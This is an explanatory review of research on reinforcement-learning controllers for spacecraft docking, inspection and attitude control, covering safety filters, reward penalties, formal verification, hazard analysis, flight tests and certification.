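| Training | 2D, filter on | 2D, filter off | 3D, filter on | 3D, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 35% | 27% |
| No filter, violations penalized | 91% | 93% | 81% | 79% |
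| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 50% | 44% |
| Filter, interventions penalized | 73% | 46% | 89% | 92% |
| Filter, corrected actions | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

In 2D, agents trained with the filter and no penalty for its interventions performed very well with the filter on. When the researchers turned it off, the average run fell from 483 seconds to 176, and the spacecraft exceeded the speed limit for 148 of those 176 seconds. The agents had learned to fly fast and rely on the filter to brake. Adding a penalty for interventions reduced this dependence in 2D. In 3D, agents trained with the penalty did as well without the filter as with it.

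The ablation study concludes that dependence can form only in agents trained with a filter. By its own test, however, the agents in the table's first row were dependent too. They had never trained with a filter, yet their success in 2D fell from 73% to 27% when it was turned off, slightly below the 34% for agents that had trained with it. Both groups had a reward with no penalty for breaking the speed limit. So the missing penalty probably explains more of the failure than the filter does, and the filter mainly hid the problem from anyone who tested only with it on.

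The penalty for interventions was also very small. In 2D, the agents that trained with it still triggered the filter about 108 times per run and lost only 0.11 in total, about a tenth of the reward for docking. An unfiltered agent would have lost at least 10.8 for the same number of seconds over the limit. But the same penalty was enough in 3D, where the filter almost never intervened, so its size cannot fully explain the interventions in 2D. The researchers left the effect of different penalty sizes to future work.

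Dependence also varied with the random seed, and the study found that agents "sometimes" become dependent. In their later overview of the STARS program, Hobbs and colleagues made the stronger claim that agents will become dependent if the reward does not reinforce safe behavior.

PPO performed worst when the corrected action was recorded. Agents trained this way almost never docked, with or without the filter. With the filter off, they balanced the pendulum for an average of only 65 steps, while the other PPO agents balanced it for the full 200. The researchers suggest that constant corrections near the boundary kept the agents from exploring alternatives.

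### Which filter to train with

The next table compares the filter types for PPO agents trained with a penalty for interventions and then tested with the filter off. "Over limit" is the average number of seconds per run in which the spacecraft broke a speed constraint.

| Filter used in training | 2D success | 2D over limit | 3D success | 3D over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 89% | 1.2 | 93% | 1.0 |
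| Explicit optimization | 80% | 153 | 89% | 6.0 |
| Implicit switching | 46% | 148 | 92% | 1.2 |
| Implicit optimization | 77% | 156 | 0% | 78 |

The researchers recommend explicit switching filters for training. Because a switching filter acts only at the last moment, the agent tries a wider range of commands and learns more from them than it would under an optimization filter.

The success rates alone are weak evidence for this. The researchers trained a new batch of unfiltered agents for each filter comparison, and in 2D the four batches trained with a violation penalty docked in 68%, 93%, 69% and 76% of runs with the filter off. Since none of these agents had trained with a filter, a spread of about 25 points can arise from chance or from some uncontrolled difference between batches. The gap between the explicit filters is only nine points, too small to mean much given that spread. The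 time over the speed limit is much better evidence, because all four unfiltered batches averaged about one second, while agents trained with the optimization filters averaged more than 150 seconds.

The zero for implicit optimization in 3D is probably due more to that filter than to learning. The filter intervened at nearly every step, whichever agent was flying. Agents trained without a filter docked in 80% of their runs, but in only 3% when the researchers turned this filter on.

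The explicit switching filter may also not have held the speed limit strictly. In 2D, agents trained with it and no penalty scored an average of −22.5 with the filter on, although closing the distance and docking should have given them about 2. The difference is almost exactly 0.1 for each of their 242 interventions, and 0.1 is the minimum deduction for exceeding the limit. The spacecraft was therefore probably slightly too fast nearly every time the filter acted. The study's tables cannot confirm this, because they count interventions when the filter is on and violations only when it is off.

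For most purposes, the researchers recommended training without a filter and penalizing violations. If training itself has to be safe, they recommended using a filter and penalizing its interventions. They judged a well-designed reward to be generally more important than safe exploration.

This advice comes from tests in simple environments where the agent observes its state exactly. Each environment used only one intervention penalty, 1 for the pendulum and 0.001 for docking. The finding that PPO benefits more from a filter than SAC is especially uncertain, because the environments' developers had chosen the docking rewards with PPO in mind. In 2D, no group of SAC agents docked in more than 6% of its runs, so a filter had little success to improve.

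### Whether a filter speeds up training

In their 2026 framework paper, Hobbs and colleagues write that guardrails accelerate training by keeping exploration within safe states, but they give no data or citation for this. The ablation study supports the narrower claim that PPO agents needed fewer simulated steps to learn with a filter, especially when they were also penalized for interventions. But with the explicit switching filter, unfiltered agents that were penalized for violations learned at a similar rate. Agents trained with the optimization filters had their first successes sooner but took longer to reach a high total reward.

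*Learning When to Act* (May 2026), by Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, who are not part of Hobbs's team, makes a stronger case for training with a filter. They trained agents to choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update, since fewer updates reduce sensing, computing and communication. Their filter predicts the vehicle's tilt one step ahead. If the tilt would be too large, the filter switches to a standard control law and the shortest update interval, and the agent loses 100 points of reward.

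When the researchers removed the filter and this penalty, the average time between updates fell on all three of their smaller systems:

- On a pendulum, from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds.
- On a cart balancing a pole, from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds.
- On a quadrotor simulated in two dimensions, from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds.

Much of the apparent conflict with the ablation study arises because the comparisons remove different things. Removing the filter and its penalty together is like going from the fourth configuration in the list above to the first, which was harmful in docking too. In the batches for the explicit switching filter, that change lowered success with the filter off from 89% to 47% in 2D and from 93% to 23% in 3D. The ablation study recommends training without a filter only if violations carry a penalty.

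Haroon and colleagues also ran a similar test, replacing the filter with a penalty that increased during training when the agent broke the limit. On the three smaller systems, these agents had update intervals 21 to 52 percent shorter than the filtered agents, with violation rates of up to 35 percent. This goes against the docking results, but differences between the tasks may explain why. A spacecraft that is slightly too fast can still brake, while a pendulum or quadrotor that tilts too far may be impossible to recover by the next update. The measure also rewards agents for waiting as long as they can between updates, which takes them close to the safety limit.

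The advantage largely disappeared on a more detailed quadrotor with 12 state variables, where agents trained with the increasing penalty matched the filtered ones, with no violations. Removing the filter left the update interval almost unchanged, though the quadrotor tilted about twice as much.

The two studies' results also differ on which algorithm works best with a filter. PPO failed in the 2026 study. Its best interval on the pendulum was about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 for a method that replays stored experience. The researchers attribute this to large, rare penalties, which are easier to learn from when the algorithm can revisit them. The best choice seems to depend on the rewards, and neither study provides a general rule.

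In the robustness tests, the filter took over from the trained cart-pole controller in only 0.04% of steps under normal conditions, but in 13.9% of steps with the system's mass reduced by 30%. A controller that rarely needs its filter in the simulation it trained on may therefore need it often on a vehicle that differs from the model. Comparing performance with the filter on and off under training conditions alone would not reveal this dependence.

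### Inspection and the choice of thrust

After docking, the STARS team moved to inspection, in which a deputy flies around the chief to view its surface. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, modeled the chief as a sphere with 99 points. The deputy inspects a point when it has a clear line of sight to the point and the Sun lights it. The agent observes its position and velocity, the Sun's angle, the number of points inspected so far and the direction of the nearest uninspected cluster. It earns 0.1 for each new point, loses 1 for a collision and is penalized for using fuel. The fuel penalty starts low and rises once the agent inspects more than 90 percent of the points, so the agent learns to inspect the chief before it learns to save fuel.

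The study examined whether a network should choose any thrust within a range or pick from a short list. Spacecraft operators generally prefer thrusters that are fully on or off. A network with a continuous range also rarely outputs exactly zero, so it uses a little fuel at almost every step. An untrained agent picks no thrust at all once in 27 tries with three choices per axis, but only about once in a million tries with 101.

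Across 480 agents, inspection went best when the controller could choose only full thrust in either direction or no thrust on each axis, with full thrust set at only 0.1 newtons. An inspecting deputy can coast for long periods and needs few corrections. Docking requires constant small adjustments, and the researchers judged continuous thrust of up to 0.1 newtons best for it. Agents with that option succeeded 84% of the time, with a total velocity change (a measure of fuel use) of 11.6 m/s. Two lists of allowed thrusts that mixed large and small values reached 100% success but used more fuel, so an operator who cares more about docking than about fuel might prefer one of them.

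These percentages are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarter of the results. They are a stable measure of typical performance, but a score of 100% is possible even if up to a quarter of the runs failed. The docking agents were trained with a penalty for speeding, and their interquartile mean time over the speed limit was zero when they used continuous thrust. The discarded runs could still have included violations, which are what matter for a safety constraint.

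The team then made the inspection task harder. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* added rotation, so the deputy has to point its sensor as well as move, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) extended the task to varying numbers of deputies. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied what the network observes. Agents with little information still learned to inspect most of the points, but extra sensors helped them learn faster and use less fuel. Using one reference frame consistently mattered more than the choice of frame.

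Other STARS agents chose only waypoints and left the thrusters to a low-level controller. In a study with three inspecting satellites and 20 inspection points, the agents had trouble learning to avoid one another. According to the program overview by Hobbs and colleagues, a collision was effectively guaranteed when two waypoints were less than 250 meters apart and the satellites' paths were likely to cross. The team also trained agents over a range of priorities so that an operator can change the balance between saving fuel and inspecting during a mission. These agents used significantly less fuel than the standard ones and still inspected well.

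### Training for safety without a filter in flight

Some researchers want the network itself to satisfy the constraints, without a filter in operation. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) argue that filters need solvers or monitors that are too demanding for a small satellite's computer. This objection applies more to optimization filters than to explicit switching filters, which need little computation.

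Their study shows how a harsh penalty can keep an agent from docking. They began with an existing method where each violation carries a chance of cutting off all future reward. Near the dock, the speed limit is so strict that almost any approach risks a violation, so the agent earns more reward by hovering just outside. On a simulated CubeSat, a small standardized satellite, such agents entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of runs and never completed the task. When the researchers added a separate estimate of future success that violations do not cut off, the completion rate rose to 79.4%. Average compliance with the constraints fell from 97.1% to 94.5%, entirely because the satellite lost its line of sight to the target more often. An agent trained with no constraints docked more often but complied only 83.9% of the time.

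In *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Carer and Abdin (2026) limit how often an inspecting spacecraft may enter a forbidden sphere around its target. Their simulation includes navigation and thrust errors, which gave one planned transfer that skirted the edge of the sphere a 62 percent chance of entering it. The designer sets an acceptable violation rate, and training adjusts a penalty until the agent meets it. The trained agents stayed within limits ranging from 1 to 20 percent. At similar coverage, they had less than half the violation rate of a planner that enlarged the sphere by a fixed margin.

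Carer and Abdin point out that a filter's guarantee does not quantify the risk that remains when navigation and thrust are imperfect. Their method lets designers set that risk, but the agent still breaks the rule some of the time, and the violation rate holds only if the simulated errors resemble the real ones.

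## Verifying, testing and certifying a learned controller

Evidence that a learned controller will complete a spacecraft's mission has to come from proofs and tests of the controller itself, because a filter that stops the spacecraft from breaking a constraint does not ensure that it completes the mission.

### What researchers have proved about a network

Formal verification deals with safety properties, which mean that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually happens. In docking, staying under the speed limit is a safety property and reaching the chief is a liveness property. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Newell and colleagues, including Hobbs, tried to prove both for the 2D docking task with the 2*n* speed limit.

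Verification started with the controller from the 2022 benchmark, which had two hidden layers of 256 nodes. The checks were slow, and the verification program found counterexamples in many regions. In one counterexample, the deputy started about 0.7 meters from the chief, moved steadily away and turned back only after many steps.

The researchers therefore trained a new controller to be easier to verify. They cut each hidden layer to 20 nodes and switched to a piecewise linear activation function, which verification programs handle better. They also removed the speed limit from the network's observations, changed the reward to encourage direct approaches, and started training runs within 5 meters of the chief instead of 150.

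Their proof uses *k*-induction, which here means checking what happens *k* steps after any state in a region. They showed that within 12 steps, the deputy is either closer to the chief or moving more slowly. A deputy that never got closer would have to keep slowing down by at least a fixed amount. Its speed cannot fall below zero, so it must eventually start moving toward the chief.

The check covered positions up to 25 meters from the chief and velocities up to 0.2 m/s along each axis. The researchers split this space into 71 regions. The slowest region took about 72 minutes to check and the average just over three minutes, for a total of nearly four hours, not counting attempts that timed out. The regions near the dock were the hardest to check.

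This does not prove that the deputy docks, since it could start moving toward the chief and then turn away. Mandal and colleagues left the missing step of the proof to future work. The argument also works only if the result holds at every state the deputy visits, but a deputy moving outward at the 25-meter boundary can leave the checked region on its next step.

A second method gave a stronger result. The researchers trained another network, called a neural Lyapunov barrier certificate, to assign a score to every state. The score must start below one threshold, exceed a higher threshold in every unsafe state, and fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the deputy docks. The score has a lower limit and cannot fall forever, so the deputy must eventually dock. The deputy also cannot enter an unsafe state on the way, because its score would have to rise. Whenever the verification program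 finds a state that breaks these conditions, the researchers add it to the training data and train again.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), a companion paper that Hobbs did not co-write, contains the proof of both docking and safe speed. It also reports simulations of networks of various sizes, with 4,000 runs for each. Even small networks learned to dock fairly easily, but large ones still did not reliably obey the speed limit, which a filter can enforce.

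These methods suit small problems because the number of regions grows quickly with the number of state variables. The 2D task has four variables, so dividing the range of each into ten gives 10,000 regions. A satellite that moves and rotates in three dimensions has at least 12 variables and would need a trillion. Coarser divisions lump more states together, which can make the analysis less accurate. Mandal and colleagues also tried dividing the space into cells and tracing which cells the deputy could reach from each one. Because each cell contained many states, they kept finding loops and escape routes that no real trajectory has to follow, and they gave up on the method.

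### Tracing a hazard through the whole system

A proof about the network or the filter doesn't cover how either one connects to the rest of the system. A command can arrive late, or one component can send a speed in feet per second to another that expects knots. Analysts use Systems Theoretic Process Analysis to find such hazards before anyone builds the system. For each command and feedback signal, they ask whether it would be dangerous to send it in the wrong situation, fail to send it, or get its timing or duration wrong.

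Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, applied the method for the first time to a neural network with a filter. They analyzed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft while an optimization filter keeps the wingman away from the lead and inside the test range. The wingman would be the X-62A or the Calspan Learjet, with a safety pilot on board as backup.

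One chain in the analysis runs as follows:

- **Accident:** someone dies or is injured, or an aircraft is damaged.
- **Hazard:** the wingman comes too close to another aircraft.
- **Unsafe action:** the filter sends a corrected command too late to keep the aircraft apart.
- **Scenario:** the filter's calculation takes longer than the time allowed for one control cycle.
- **Requirement:** the filter must finish its calculation within a portion of the cycle.

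In this scenario the filter finds a safe command and no part breaks, but the aircraft could still collide. Engineers have to decide how large the portion should be, then measure whether the filter keeps to it.

The STARS team measured how long its spacecraft inspection controllers took to run. According to the program overview by Hobbs and colleagues, the neural networks and most of the filter configurations always took less than 2 milliseconds on both commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. At ten commands a second, that is less than 2 percent of the cycle. But the longest time observed is not a guaranteed maximum, and the overview gives no timings for radiation-hardened processors, which are the most robust in orbit but usually the slowest. The filter also took longer when the primary controller's commands were unsafe.

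Other hazards in the 2022 analysis come from how people use the filter. A test engineer might switch it off and then turn it back on when the wingman is already too close to the lead for the filter's guarantee to hold. The cockpit interface therefore has to check the separation and warn the crew before they restart the filter.

The filter also does not cover some dangers. It has no model of jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so the researchers want the network to learn to avoid it and the safety pilot to watch for it. Many of the other requirements also rely on the pilot to take over if the filter fails, an option that a satellite lacks. The paper describes its requirements as early work, and it analyzes a planned test rather than reporting a completed one.

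### From simulation to orbit

The 2026 framework paper by Hobbs and colleagues describes a sequence of tests that adds real components in stages. Each test runs in a closed loop, so the controller's commands change the satellite's state and what the controller observes next. Spacecraft engineers often test flight software on recorded data instead. That can confirm that a program runs on the processor, but it can't show how a series of the program's decisions would affect the satellite.

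The paper's case study used a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox, in low Earth orbit. A neural network chose the orientations the satellite should turn to. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a specified direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

| Stage | What it introduces | Case study |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Textbook equations first, then a detailed model of the satellite | Thousands of tests with the textbook equations, then more detailed simulations |
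| Processor in the loop | The flight processor, connected to a simulator | Ten tests |
| Hardware in the loop | Flight hardware such as control boards, sensors and reaction wheels | Eight tests, with a copy of the satellite's attitude control board |
| Robotic emulation | Robotic arms, drones or air bearings that physically reproduce the motion | Skipped, mainly because the tests involved no perception |
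| Orbit | The complete satellite in space | Flight test on the CubeSat |

The processor tests revealed both of the faults that the paper describes. The attitude commands were calculated incorrectly, and the network sent commands too often, before the satellite had settled from its previous maneuver. For future missions, Hobbs and colleagues recommend many cheap simulations, focused processor tests, and hardware tests only for high-risk scenarios or final designs. The hardware tests in the case study did not include deliberate sensor or actuator faults, so they provide little evidence about how the controller performs when a component fails.

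During the test in orbit, the Sun gradually approached the sensor's target direction. The network turned the sensor away and kept it at least 45 degrees from the Sun, but from about 1,250 seconds into the test it missed the requirement to point within 30 degrees of the target. The miss may have been unavoidable. Once the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target direction, no attitude can satisfy both requirements, and the right choice is to stay clear of the Sun and miss the pointing requirement.

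The team also evaluated a performance monitor called BetterNet on the flight data. BetterNet is a statistical model, fitted to simulations, that uses the activity of the network's internal nodes to predict whether the satellite will meet both requirements. Its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed the pointing requirement, which would be enough time for an operator or a simpler controller to step in. But one correct warning is not enough to establish how often the monitor would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

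Hobbs and colleagues ran their comparison simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The simulations matched the flight closely, with an attitude error that was usually under 5 degrees and was largest just after big turns. This supports their model of the satellite, but it is too weak to support their conclusion that ground tests can accurately predict behavior in orbit, because an engineer who has to approve a flight in advance does not know the starting conditions exactly. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preflight tests are mainly useful for showing trends and expected bounds.

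The paper also leaves the filter's performance to later work. It attributes Sun avoidance to the network, but without data on the filter, readers cannot rule out that the network depends on it, a problem the team found in its docking simulations.

Attitude control is a sensible first test because mistakes are less dangerous than they are when steering toward another spacecraft. The University of Würzburg had already demonstrated attitude control with a neural network that commanded the actuators more directly. The STARS evidence for controllers that move a satellite from place to place comes from ground tests. In one AFRL laboratory, drones fly scaled-down versions of satellite trajectories. The team first had the drones play back simulated data, then fed their measured positions back to the network and filter. Centimeters of error in the laboratory can correspond to meters in space, so this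 was a demanding test of robustness to noise. The program overview reports that the controller stayed on task and within its constraints, but gives no error rates.

Researchers at Georgia Tech tested an attitude filter with people acting as the unverified controller. The people steered a platform with a joystick while a laser marked where the platform's sensor was pointing, and the filter kept the laser out of a forbidden zone.

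### Readiness and the route to certification

Hobbs and colleagues call the main obstacle to using AI on spacecraft a "trust gap." Operators do not trust systems that have had little testing, so they give them few chances to be tested. Ground tests are meant to build trust by providing evidence before launch, and filters by making it less risky to gather more in flight.

Hobbs also helped develop the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, which rate technical maturity and trust on separate scales. This is useful because a system can rate higher on one than on the other. A prototype tested in space is at level 7 on the usual technology scale, so the CubeSat controller could arguably be rated there after one flight, but that flight is much weaker evidence that operators can rely on it. When the STARS overview appeared in 2025, the team had not yet established its own system's readiness level,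 and a study with experienced spacecraft operators was still to come.

The most detailed statement on certification is *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). Hobbs led the eight-member task force that wrote it in the fall of 2024 and the following winter. This position paper makes recommendations but reports no new experiments. It identifies safety assurance and the training of engineers as the two most urgent gaps.

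The task force argues that the usual way of rating risk, by severity and probability, works poorly for neural networks. Probability works for a part that wears out, because engineers can measure the average time between failures. A network that stays fixed after training does not fail at random like this, but a slightly different observation may produce a drastically different command. The task force thinks engineers probably need another measure of risk, and that one measure may not work for every kind of autonomy.

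The paper recommends managing risk instead of trying to prove safety. Engineers would judge each verification procedure by how much assurance it provides for its cost, and use operating limits to contain the remaining risks. They would fly a minimal version of a system early to find wrong assumptions, and agree on tailored criteria with certification authorities through trial programs. Run time assurance is central to this plan. Pairing a complex network with a simpler filter may make certification feasible, because most of what has to be proved then concerns the filter.

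This is a plausible near-term route for an uncrewed satellite, although a collision could still harm other operators. It is harder to defend for passenger aircraft, which have an excellent safety record under very strict requirements. According to the white paper, the safety gained from existing procedures is hard to measure, but that also makes it hard to know how much safety would be lost by removing them.

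A certified filter would also solve only part of the problem. According to the 2021 tutorial, engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, and AIAA describes run time assurance as a complement to methods applied during design. For example, certifying the CubeSat's Sun avoidance would not establish that it can point the sensor.

Existing standards address the aircraft's behavior and the neural network separately. The white paper's annex lists ASTM F3269, a standard practice for safely bounding the flight behavior of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. This is close to Hobbs's approach, which also limits what the aircraft does. The annex also lists two reports by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on design assurance for neural networks.

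The general standards fit learned controllers poorly. They include SAE's ARP4754, on developing aircraft systems, and the airworthiness regulations of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engineers normally trace each requirement to the part of the design that fulfills it and back again, but the task force warns that this may be impossible inside an AI model. The annex lists no standard specific to machine learning from the FAA, SAE or the European standards body EUROCAE.

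In less technical settings, Hobbs has also argued for faster development. AIAA's *Agility Matters* (2024), an article that also promoted the institute's next conference, quotes her warning that without a strategy for autonomy, "we risk other countries moving ahead." She was also one of eight contributors to an Aerospace America review of the year's work on intelligent systems, a news roundup that does not assess the evidence.

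None of these proposals settles how to verify a controller that keeps learning in orbit. The 2026 framework paper describes three phases of expected progress. In the first, engineers train a network on the ground and leave it unchanged after launch. In the second, they continue training on the ground and send periodic updates, which they can test before use. In the third, the satellite trains its own network, leaving little opportunity to test a new version before it takes control.

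The framework covers only the first two phases. In the third, Hobbs and colleagues expect to rely heavily on filters and performance monitors. The filter's proof would still hold after each change to the network. A monitor such as BetterNet is more vulnerable to these changes, because engineers fit it to one network's internal activity, which further training alters.
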